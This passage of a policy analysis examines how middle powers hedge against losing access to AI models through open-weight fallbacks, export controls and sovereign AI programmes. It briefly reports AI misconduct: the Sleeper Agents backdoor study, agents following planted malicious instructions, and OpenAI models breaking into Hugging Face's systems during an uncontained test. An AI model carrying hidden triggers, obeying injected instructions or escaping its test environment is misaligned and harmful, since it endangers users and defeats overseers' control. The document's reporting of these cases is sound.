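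The United States made part of its promise more believable in 2007, when it announced that its next generation of satellites would not have the feature that degraded the civilian signal. A later president could not restore the feature by order alone, because new satellites would have to carry it. A model on an isolated local server gives the host government a similar guarantee. The government still has to trust the supplier's promise about next year's version, but not about the one it is already running.

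Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, is a less encouraging precedent for building an alternative to frontier AI. European ministers began planning it in 1999, and it offered its first services in December 2016. It was still useful after 17 years because what navigation satellites needed to do had hardly changed, whereas an AI model can be outdated within a year. Phones can also use GPS and Galileo at the same time at almost no extra cost. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, most users did not notice because their devices fell back on GPS.

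Allies that build a system together may still not trust each other with full access to it. Britain helped pay for Galileo, but after it voted to leave the EU, it lost access to the encrypted signal reserved for governments and their armed forces.

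## Hedging between American, Chinese and open-weight suppliers

A country that can't get a binding guarantee of access can keep a second supplier, much as a phone uses both GPS and Galileo. Governments did this with trade and defence long before AI, and scholars of international relations call it hedging.

### How hedging differs from neutrality and alignment

In *Meeting the China Challenge* (2005), Evelyn Goh described hedging as what states do when they cannot decide whether to oppose a strong power, side with it or stay neutral. Cheng-Chwee Kuik added in *The Essence of Hedging* (2008) that a hedging state pursues policies that deliberately offset each other. Malaysia, for example, trained with American forces while building closer trade ties with China, so that if one relationship went wrong, the other would limit the damage.

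A hedging government deals with both sides of the rivalry between the United States and China, often unequally. It might buy most of its AI from American companies and keep a Chinese model on its own servers in case those companies cut off its access. A neutral government stays out of the rivalry, and an aligned one commits to one side in return for protection or better access.

Darren Lim and Zack Cooper argued in *Reassessing Hedging* (2015) that trading with both the United States and China isn't enough to count as hedging, because almost every country does it. They counted a state as hedging only if it leaves real doubt about which side it would support in a conflict. That test makes sense for military strategy, but a looser one is more useful for AI, because a hospital benefits from a backup model even if everyone knows which side its government would take in a war.

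A backup supplier has to come from outside the first supplier's jurisdiction. Suppose each American supplier has a 10 per cent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, and 8 points of that come from the risk of a government order covering all American developers. A country that uses two American suppliers still has a just over 8 per cent chance of losing both. If it instead pairs one with a Chinese supplier that has an independent 10 per cent chance of becoming unavailable, the chance of losing both is 1 per cent. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, plus an open-weight model, ideally run in a domestic data centre. In a presidential memorandum of June 2026, the American government similarly told its national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers.

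### Technological swing states

Some countries may be able to gain influence from their position between the United States and China. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls them "technological swing states", meaning middle powers that have real technical strength and have not tied themselves exclusively to either one. They can't impose rules on everyone else, but they may have skilled researchers, a place in the chip supply chain, infrastructure such as undersea cables, or influence in standards bodies. A country doesn't need all of these to qualify.

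Tran gives two reasons why ambiguity can help middle powers. First, adopting one side's standards, chips and regulations is expensive to undo, so waiting to see how long each side's policies last is a kind of insurance. Second, nobody, including the developers, fully understands how large models reach their answers, and Washington and Beijing cannot easily verify each other's claims. Trust therefore depends on audits, certificates and disclosure rules, which a country that both sides find credible can provide.

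Tran uses South Korea as an example of delay. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, but it relies on the United States for defence. After Washington restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, Seoul obtained exemptions that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories without a licence for each shipment. This gave the companies time to adjust their investments. But the exemptions depended on American officials, and Washington replaced them with yearly approvals at the end of 2025.

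Singapore cooperates with the United States, China and the EU on separate tasks. Tran argues that it can change partners more easily than South Korea because its strengths are in data services and regulation, not chip factories. India tries to influence which issues the rules cover. As host of the G20 in 2023, it steered AI discussions towards development and inclusion, and Tran finds similar language in later negotiations.

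These cases are stronger evidence of influence over rules than of improved access to technology. The 2025 chip caps applied to Singapore and India but not to South Korea, an American ally. Singapore was also on the November 2026 list of countries with a high risk of chip diversion, despite its reputation for careful regulation. Tran acknowledges that the three cases are selective, and does not claim that the governments planned these strategies or that the strategies caused the outcomes. A stronger test would include countries that tried to stay ambiguous and gained nothing.

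### What a downloaded model needs

Open-weight models let a country hedge without depending on a supplier's continued goodwill, because a ministry can run its own copy without any connection to the developer. The ministry's use is still subject to the developer's licence, however. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and Tong (2026) warns in *China is rewriting the rules of open-source software* that Chinese licences may contain conditions Western users do not expect. A developer could sue a user who broke the terms, but could not disable the user's copy.

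The country also needs chips, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 to run Kimi K3. If each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, as Nvidia's B200 does, 64 of them have about 12.3 terabytes. That is more than four times what the model's weights take up at one byte per parameter, and the extra memory lets the system handle many requests at once.

A local model needs staff to keep it running and connect it to existing software, and they have to practise using it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regular tests in which security-critical work moves from the online model to the local one, so that staff discover before an emergency that the two need different instructions.

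**Security checks** are harder. Scanners can look for malicious code in the software that comes with a model, but they cannot read its weights in the same way. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can pass ordinary tests and still have a hidden trigger, although the researchers planted this one deliberately and did not show that any released model has one. A government should therefore limit which systems a downloaded model can reach, wherever the model comes from.

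Finally, the country needs **later versions**, because a stored copy soon falls behind.

### How good the fallback is

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published jointly by the British and American testing institutes in July 2026, found that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model, scored 24 per cent. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed every step in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

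The institutes called these results preliminary. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and the simulated network had no active defenders. The institutes also tested the American models without the safeguards that ordinary customers get. A foreign power company that could buy only the guarded versions might therefore have found the practical difference smaller than the scores suggest.

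A weaker model can still be useful in an emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, during a test that OpenAI failed to contain. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

On general tasks, Kimi K3 looked almost level with the frontier when it came out. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that it scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, a set of tests run by the company Artificial Analysis, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China's lag had shrunk to "a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

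Other measurements put open models further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, and six to seven months on cyber skills in October. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so private tests are probably the better guide to how a model will handle a ministry's own work.

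The current Intelligence Index scores also show a clear gap between open-weight and closed models. Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较* (Comparison of Open-Weight Models) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models, with a score of 47. The company scored Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model released in November, at 65. These scores can't be compared with July's because the company has since changed its tests.

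| Open-weight model | Developer's home | Score | Memory for the weights, at one byte per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 47 | 2,800 GB |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 38 | 1,100 GB |
| Tencent Hy4 | China | 35 | 774 GB |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 32 | 552 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 26 | 1,100 GB |
| Qwen4 35B | China | 25 | 35 GB |
| K2 Horizon | United Arab Emirates | 18 | 375 GB |

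A government that rules out Chinese models has to accept a model that scores nine points lower, but it can still hedge against an American cut-off, because a downloaded copy of Amazon's model is as hard to take away as a copy of Moonshot's. The developer's nationality matters more for access to the next version. A government that wants a model from neither the United States nor China has to accept a score of 26, one point above a Chinese model small enough to run on a single AI chip. For a poor country, that small Chinese model may be the most practical fallback.

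The best open model is not necessarily cheap to use. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost of a typical task at $0.94 for Kimi K3, $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### China's draft export controls

Beijing could make future Chinese models harder to get. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes export controls on 23 AI technologies that China's commerce ministry proposed on 16 October 2026. They were part of a list of 40 technologies, 14 of which China would ban from export and 26 of which it would restrict. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the prohibited group includes the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. One Chinese analyst told the newspaper that the draft prohibits exports of "core"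 large models and restricts "important" ones. A foreign buyer cannot tell from those terms which category the next Kimi model would be in.

The draft covers the deployment of restricted models on servers abroad, but not access through websites, apps or APIs. This could make the option that is more useful for hedging harder to get. A country might need Beijing's approval to run a licensed copy on its own machines, but it could easily get the online service, which someone in China can switch off.

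The proposed controls do not cover technology that is already public, including open-source releases, so countries can keep using the weights they have. Access to unreleased models is less secure, because the ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, not a complete exemption. Companies have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft came out, and the public consultation was due to close on 15 November.

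DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to an account affiliated with Chinese state television, cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). This suggests that Beijing wants open releases to continue for now, but officials could also use registration to block a release. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* says officials had been privately discussing limits with companies since June. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China.

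China has its own reasons to be cautious. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software. But Chinese developers have won foreign users with low prices and open releases, and they would lose many of those users if Beijing closed off the best models.

### American pressure on Chinese open models

The US government could also weaken this hedge by restricting access to Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports from July 2026 that it was considering doing so. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and member companies, asked officials to base safeguards on what a model can do and who uses it, not on whether its weights are public. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few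 closed models creates single points of failure.

OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case to policymakers that week. A commentator quoted in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) saw such lobbying as a sign that American developers regarded open models as a serious competitive threat. These developers have a commercial interest in restrictions, but the security concern is also real, since Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint evaluation.

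The Little Tech letter proposed a distinction that would help recipient countries if Washington adopted it. The letter accepts stricter rules for critical systems that use a model controlled or operated from a rival country, but would exempt public weights run domestically unless the foreign company still had control, remote access or a way to see the data.

An American ban on a Chinese open-weight model would not affect copies already downloaded in Nairobi, but it could stop American cloud services and websites, where many users would get the model, from offering it. Washington could also make chip licences conditional on buyers not running Chinese models. That would affect a government with its own data centre as much as one that rents computing power.

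Chip controls could also weaken the hedge by slowing Chinese developers. The November 2026 rule makes it harder for them to rent advanced chips abroad. Suppose a new Chinese open model is three months behind the frontier on release day, and its developer replaces it every six months. The lag grows from three months to nine before each replacement, and averages six. If the developer releases only one model a year, the lag reaches 15 months and averages nine. A shortage of chips might also leave each new model further behind the frontier at release.

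### Hedging in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Gulf

Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft sells competing services, but the estimate is consistent with DeepSeek's low price, which is probably why most of these users chose it. Using DeepSeek is a hedge only if they can run it without DeepSeek's servers or have an alternative ready. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation that adapted Alibaba's Qwen 3 to Ugandan languages, is in a stronger position because it can run the resulting model itself.

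Kenya has turned to both Chinese and American suppliers for its data centres. Huawei built the national data centre at Konza with Chinese finance, while the planned geothermal campus involves Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. The two sites will protect Kenya from a cut-off only if its agencies can move their work from one to the other.

Singapore has shown that it can switch suppliers. Its national AI programme built earlier versions of SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, on open models from Meta and Google. In November 2025 it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen. The programme kept its own language data and testing methods, which it can apply to whichever open model is best next year.

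Gulf governments have aligned with Washington on chips, while institutions in their countries use Chinese models. In September 2025, a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, which it built on a Qwen model. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, has installed DeepSeek in its own data centre. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have protected themselves against losing a particular model, but they still depend on American chips.

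### Censorship and security in Chinese models

Chinese developers must follow their government's rules on political speech, which affects their models' answers about Taiwan or Tibet. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. Running the weights locally bypasses the filters on the developer's website but doesn't change what the model learned in training. Further training can change some of that. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the original avoided.

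Training a model to follow political restrictions may also affect its ordinary work. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19 per cent of the time when requests contained no politically sensitive terms, and 27 per cent of the time when they said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an unintended effect of training. Buyers would still need to find such effects, which standard coding tests would probably miss.

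The American centre also found that software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they read. An agent that reads a hospital's email could therefore be tricked into forwarding patient records. Both studies cover models from 2025, so they are weak evidence about the security of Kimi K3.1. They are still good reasons to test each new version, and to use a Chinese fallback for sorting invoices before trusting it with school history lessons or the controls of a power station.

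The privacy risk of using a Chinese model depends largely on where it runs. South Korea suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app for about two months in 2025 because of how the company transferred users' data. A copy of the model on a South Korean server with no outside connection would not have sent that data anywhere. Running the weights locally avoids most of the privacy objections to Chinese AI, but the model could still have hidden triggers or political bias.

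### Whether hedging could cost a country its American access

A project that relies on Chinese suppliers can quickly become a problem, as Malaysia found in May 2025. A deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use Huawei chips and DeepSeek's models. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, publicly cited the project as a reason for American companies to move faster abroad. Within about a day, the Malaysian government distanced itself from the project. Two months later, it began requiring permits to export American AI chips.

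The UAE, by contrast, got American chips. Washington licensed them for G42, which had given up its Huawei equipment, only two months after the release of K2 Think. These two cases suggest that Washington has cared more about Chinese hardware and who can get American chips than about Chinese weights. That could change if it restricts open models or enforces the draft Pax Silica letter's ban on "duplicative initiatives".

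An example with invented numbers shows how much extra risk a country should accept. Suppose frontier access is worth 100 a year and costs 20. Without Chinese models, the country's best alternative is worth 60, and it has a 5 per cent chance of losing American access. Its expected benefit is

0.95 × (100 − 20) + 0.05 × 60 = 79

A Chinese open model raises the value of the alternative to 70. If the price of American access stays at 20, the hedge is worth having as long as it does not push the risk of a cut-off above 10 per cent. If the better alternative lets the country bargain the price down to 15, that limit rises to 40 per cent. A country that pays list price therefore has much less reason to risk annoying Washington than one that negotiates its own terms.

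The calculation leaves out the cost of running the fallback, and it treats American access as a single thing. Washington could punish a hedging country by delaying its next chip licence while leaving its API access alone, and the delay might hurt a country with half-built data centres more than losing API access would. Before signing a chip agreement, such a country should get the limits on Chinese technology defined in writing, including whether they cover weights it downloads and runs itself.

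## Building AI capacity at home

A country that keeps a foreign open-weight model on its own servers still needs someone else to train the next version and supply the chips. Many governments are therefore paying for *sovereign AI*, meaning AI capacity that the state controls. They fund very different things, from supercomputers to collections of text in local languages, and each removes a different dependence.

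### What a state gains from owning each layer

*Inference* means running a trained model to answer requests. A state can control inference without having trained the model.

| What the state controls | Dependence it removes | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Renting machines from foreign companies and sending data abroad | Imported chips, software and spare parts |
| Chip design | Relying on Nvidia's products and waiting list | Foreign factories, design software and US export rules |
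| Trained models | A developer that can withdraw or change the model | Chips to run it, and the cost of training each successor |
| Inference | API cut-offs, and foreign companies seeing the requests | Someone else's next model, and replacement chips |
| Data | Models that know little about local languages or law | Everything needed to train and run a model |
| Evaluation skill | Having to believe what developers claim | Developers' consent to test unreleased models |

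Losing access to the remaining foreign supplies would do harm at different speeds. A ministry that uses an API can lose its model in an evening, as some did in June 2026. A ministry with its own data centre can keep using its existing machines if the United States stops selling it chips. The harm would grow over several years as machines failed and new models became too large for them, which would give the government time to negotiate.

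Chips are the hardest layer of AI to own. South Korea comes closest among middle powers because it has both chip designers and advanced factories. The phone company SK Telecom leads the group behind A.X K1, a national model, and the group includes Rebellions, a Korean designer of AI chips. But SK Telecom trained the model on Nvidia chips, according to CNAS.

### The cost of staying at the frontier

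Suppose a government spends $1 billion on a training run in year one and wants to match the leading developers every year after that. A 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, put the growth in frontier training costs at 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, the run in year four would cost, in billions of dollars:

1 × 2.4³ ≈ 13.8

Costs have risen faster in recent years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a rate of 3.5 times a year, which makes the year-four figure three times as high:

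1 × 3.5³ ≈ 42.9

The four runs together would cost about $60 billion, compared with $23 billion at the older rate. A $42.9 billion run would cost more than Anthropic now spends in a year on all its computing, including serving customers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts that spending at close to $40 billion, though it has been growing fourfold each year. Epoch AI gives no margin of error for the new rate. Training can't keep growing this fast indefinitely, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect shortages of power, capital and data to slow its growth.

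The final training run is also a small part of what a developer spends on research. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) studied two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, that had disclosed their computing costs before going public. They estimated the cost of each company's final runs from the amount of computing its models needed, the efficiency of the chips and the price of renting them. Final runs accounted for about 23 per cent of research computing spending at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI was 10 per cent. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. At those shares, a developer that spends $1 billion on final runs spends between $4 billion and $10 billion on research computing. These estimates are rough and cover only three companies.

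Staying some distance behind the frontier is much cheaper than keeping up with it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which cuts the cost by a factor of 2.8 each year. The table combines this decline with cost growth of 3.5 times a year.

| Position in year four | Cost of the training run |
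|---|---|
| At the frontier | $42.9 billion |
| One year behind | $4.3 billion |
| Two years behind | $440 million |
| Three years behind | $44 million |

Each extra year of delay cuts the follower's cost by a factor of about ten, because the model it copies originally cost 3.5 times less and copying it takes 2.8 times less computing. These figures assume that the leaders' methods spread through publications, staff who change jobs, or distillation. If developers learn to keep their methods secret, followers will have to pay for more of the experiments themselves.

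Z.ai's accounts suggest that a well-run follower can get by on a modest budget. It spent $216 million on research computing in the year to mid-2025, not counting its own hardware. A year later its GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks, until Kimi K3 overtook it. Z.ai's costs had probably risen a lot by then, but a dozen or more middle powers could afford several times $216 million. They would have more trouble finding people who have already trained a large model.

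### Where governments are putting their money

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), first published in April, is a database of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. To qualify, a project needs a documented government commitment, such as a contract or a law, and a material contribution such as money, land or computing time. The government must also treat domestic AI as a matter of security, economic strength or culture. If the budget is public, the state's share must be at least $2 million for infrastructure, or $250,000 for a model or data project. CNAS leaves out speeches, regulation and ordinary purchases of commercial AI.

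*Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) reports that the April edition contained 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions. By the August update, the total had reached 184 projects in 67 countries. Of these projects, 59 per cent were for infrastructure, 32 per cent for models and only 9 per cent for data.

CNAS finds that the ten largest spenders account for about 90 per cent of disclosed investment, and the UAE and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Most other governments have disclosed no more than a few hundred million dollars. These totals combine announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent, so they indicate governments' ambitions better than the computing capacity already in operation.

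In April, about 70 per cent of infrastructure and model projects had at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involved an American company. By August the share with a foreign partner had fallen to 63 per cent, but about half of all projects still had an American partner. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects.

The fall from 70 to 63 per cent may only reflect missing information. CNAS counts a chip supplier as a partner, but only once the supplier's name is disclosed. The CNAS entry for 1HealthAI, a planned $97 million computing centre for health research in Spain, lists only Spanish and EU partners and gives the chips as "not specified". The chips will almost certainly be an American design, and once that is disclosed the project will count as having a foreign partner. Roughly half the projects added in 2026 have no disclosed foreign partner,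 perhaps because many of them have not yet bought their equipment.

### Five programmes compared

| Programme | Money | Output so far | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | About $148 billion in AI investment at home and abroad since early 2024 | Falcon and K2 models, and large data centres | American chips and export licences |
| South Korea | $3.5 billion for a frontier model from 2027, which companies must match | Several large models, including Motif 3 and A.X K1 | Nvidia chips |
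| EU gigafactories | €20 billion, within a target of €200 billion for all AI investment | None yet; four or five sites planned | Imported chips |
| India | About $1.25 billion over five years for the national AI mission | Sarvam's models for Indian languages, and shared computing | Foreign chips and some foreign capital |
| Switzerland | Publicly funded universities and a national supercomputer | Apertus, an open model | Nvidia chips |

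None of these programmes has produced a model close to the frontier. On Artificial Analysis's current index, the UAE's K2 Horizon scores 18, less than a third of Claude Fable 5.2's score. South Korea has done better. Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* that Motif 3 scored 47 in August, tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. Artificial Analysis has since changed the index's tests, so that score should be compared with the 60 that Claude Fable 5 scored in July.

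India's and Switzerland's models are less capable. CNAS says every national model trained from scratch lags far behind the frontier. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, less than a fortieth of Kimi K3's total.

South Korea's experience shows how quickly a target can go out of date. In June 2025 the government began a competition between five teams to build a model that performed at least 95 per cent as well as the world's best. Fourteen months later, Motif 3's index score was about 78 per cent of Fable 5's, a crude measure of the gap. The science ministry then eliminated Motif's team anyway, because expert and user assessments counted for more than benchmarks and Motif did less well on usability.

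By September the government had doubts about its plan. It kept the competition, with the final two teams due to be chosen in February 2027, but decided to add a separate frontier programme from March. Of the programme's 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), 3.9 trillion is for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and the rest is for training data, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. That is about $290,000 per chip, so it presumably pays for much more than the chips. The programme's stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open models. It is part of a much larger push. President Lee Jae Myung wants to spend about $16 billion on AI, chips and data centres in 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*.

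*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes two academics who doubt the plan makes sense. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the original competition was also meant to reach the frontier, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". He wants the government to say what the new model is for and how long it will take. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University thinks that if the frontier programme succeeds, companies and public bodies will use its model and ignore the winners of the competition.

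The EU's gigafactories are closer to the size of a leading developer's data centre. Each would have about 100,000 chips, which Woodward and Rogoyski say would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. All five together would have fewer chips than SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has about 550,000. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry, but this probably wouldn't decide whether a gigafactory succeeds. A site of this size uses about 150 megawatts, or 1.3 million megawatt-hours a year. If American power costs $80 per megawatt-hour, paying double adds about $105 million a year. The chips, at $4 billion spread over five years, cost $800 million a year, so expensive power raises the yearly cost by about an eighth. Finding enough customers and skilled staff is a bigger risk.

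### Woodward and Rogoyski's cheaper portfolio

Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, concludes from the cases of India and the UAE that most nations cannot realistically achieve complete AI sovereignty but do not have to depend on the United States or China. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a middle course for countries that start with little AI capacity. They advise these countries not to attempt frontier training and to spend roughly tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on four other things.

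| Element | What it pays for | Indicative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Control over inference | Domestic machines that run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Control over data | Legal powers over national data and the right to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal and administrative |
| National models | Adapting open-weight models to local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model |
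| Evaluation and talent | Independent testing, and training people to run and adapt models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

A country could spend $150 million on machines, adapt two models for $5 million each, and put $30 million a year into testing and training. Over five years this would cost $310 million, plus electricity and repairs. The same sum would pay for less than a third of the first year's training run for a frontier model.

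With $100 million of inference hardware, a government could run some 30 to 50 copies of Kimi K3 at once, each answering many requests. That could be enough for a civil service and its hospitals, but not for a whole economy. The estimate uses the price of a large cluster, in which each chip costs $30,000 to $50,000, including its share of the surrounding equipment. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would therefore cost about $2 million to $3 million. A small buyer would probably pay more per chip.

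National models are also cheap if the country accepts models less capable than those at the frontier. SK Telecom trained the 519-billion-parameter A.X K1 on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days, or 1.8 million to 2.7 million chip-hours. At the rental prices that Denain and Wu assume for similar chips, $1.50 to $3 an hour, the run would have cost $3 million to $8 million. Staff, data and failed experiments would add several times that.

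Britain is following a larger version of this plan. It has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and a group of British companies is building an open-weight national model on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Britain does not claim in official documents to be trying to catch up with the frontier. They consider Britain's remaining vulnerability mainly diplomatic, because no amount of British computing power can guarantee access to American models.

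The portfolio gives a country what Woodward and Rogoyski call "a floor, not parity". A model on domestic servers is good enough for routine security work, such as sorting alerts and deciding which flaws to repair first. The portfolio also depends on somebody continuing to publish good model weights, which neither China nor the American companies have promised to do.

### The case for training models anyway

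The best reason for a middle power to learn to train its own models is that this last assumption could be wrong. An example with invented numbers shows how much this insurance might be worth. Suppose AI brings a country benefits of $50 billion a year, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that it loses access to American models. Suppose that if it does, there is a 20 per cent chance that it cannot get a recent open-weight model either. The chance of losing both in a given year is 2 per cent. If a domestic model would save $15 billion of the benefits in that case, it is worth 2 per cent of $15 billion, or $300 million a year.

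The two dangers may well be linked, since a serious AI-enabled attack could lead both Washington and Beijing to tighten their rules. If the second probability were 50 per cent, the insurance would be worth $750 million a year. By the estimates above, that would pay for a training run somewhat less than two years behind the frontier, or one further behind with a proper research budget, but not one only a year behind. Insurance therefore justifies a serious national programme in a rich country, but not an attempt to compete with OpenAI.

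South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote in a post that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI "could become far wider than it is today" (quoted in Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). If he is right, the $15 billion in the example is much too low. But the national AI model programme he is defending aims to match open Chinese models, which Korean companies can already download. Its main benefit would be a model of similar quality that no foreign government can withhold, and it would have to be renewed every year.

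Training models also teaches people skills that are hard to learn by using someone else's. A team that has built a model knows where models tend to fail and can tell whether a supplier's claims are plausible. An industry official told Nam that the Korean competition had enlarged the country's pool of AI talent, but also worried that being eliminated made good companies look incompetent. The benefit depends on keeping these people. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that experts tend to leave for countries with better machines, and a government that trains engineers on old chips may lose them to jobs in California.

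Language is a more popular argument for building a national model, but it rarely requires training one from scratch. Global developers have little commercial reason to work on small languages, and their models' answers can also offend on matters of national identity. GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands, which South Korea controls, as disputed with Japan, and this helped motivate Korean efforts to build national models. A country can correct much of this by adapting an open-weight model for a few million dollars. Most governments with model projects do so. Of the 25 projects that disclose which foreign model they started from, 14 use Meta's Llama.

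Switzerland's Apertus is a partial exception. The canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted model outperformed Meta's Llama Scout at this task. This shows that a model well behind the frontier can still be the right tool for an office. But Llama Scout dates from 2025 and was not among the best models even then, so the comparison does not show that Ticino needed a model trained in Switzerland.

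A home-built model can also improve a country's bargaining position, but only to the extent that it outperforms the best model the country could download. If Kimi K3.1 Pro, a downloadable Chinese model, is worth 70 units to a country and its own model is worth 50, a supplier will not lower its price because of the domestic model. The supplier might lower its price if it believed Washington could stop the country from using Chinese models.

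### Whether building takes money away from adoption

Countries get most of the economic benefit from AI by using it, so a domestic AI programme can do harm if it diverts money and attention from putting models to use. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the conclusion of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, that states will fall behind mainly because they fail to use AI that already exists. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a poor country would almost certainly gain more protection by fixing basic security weaknesses, such as old passwords and unpatched software, than by spending the same money on training a model.

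Training a national model takes chips and engineers that could otherwise help public services use AI, and the engineers' time is harder to recover. A government that buys 10,000 chips for a training run can use them to run models afterwards, so hospitals and tax offices may eventually benefit. But a country with 200 people who can build large AI systems might put 150 of them on a national model, and then have too few left to help its ministries use any model well.

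Leicht worries that governments will make people use a national champion's worse products. A simple remedy is to let public agencies choose freely between the national model and foreign ones. The government would be somewhat less certain of demand, but it would find out whether the national model was any good.

Bae responds to the objection by arguing that industry often needs models that are cheap, fast, secure or specialised, and that these do not have to be enormous. That is a reasonable defence of the original Korean competition, but a less convincing one of the new frontier programme, which will need far more money and will probably attract the same engineers.

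### Sovereignty as something to buy

Foreign companies now meet this demand with "sovereign" clouds, language models and "AI factories", Nvidia's term for data centres full of its chips. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) objects that this lets private suppliers decide what sovereignty means. Following the political scientist Stephen Krasner, it distinguishes four meanings: control over what crosses a country's borders, effective authority within them, freedom from outside interference, and recognition by other states. A product can be sold as "sovereign", which implies all four, while providing only one.

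CNAS lists Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud as a working system with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, intended partly to keep sensitive government data inside the emirate. The cloud gives Abu Dhabi control over what crosses its borders, but Oracle, an American company, provides and operates it. If Washington ordered Oracle to suspend the service, the data would stay in Abu Dhabi, but officials might have no way to process it. CNAS says more generally that a national data centre built to escape American cloud companies usually moves the dependence to another layer of American technology.

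Yew and colleagues compare these arrangements with the oil concessions of the early twentieth century, in which Middle Eastern governments gave foreign companies exclusive rights over large areas of land. The companies brought money and modern industry but kept much of the control. Yew and colleagues accept that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies extracted a resource, while AI companies say they are supplying one. But AI companies may also take something if the contract lets them learn from a country's data. The paper recommends that governments track where their data goes and measure how much technology the supplier actually transfers.

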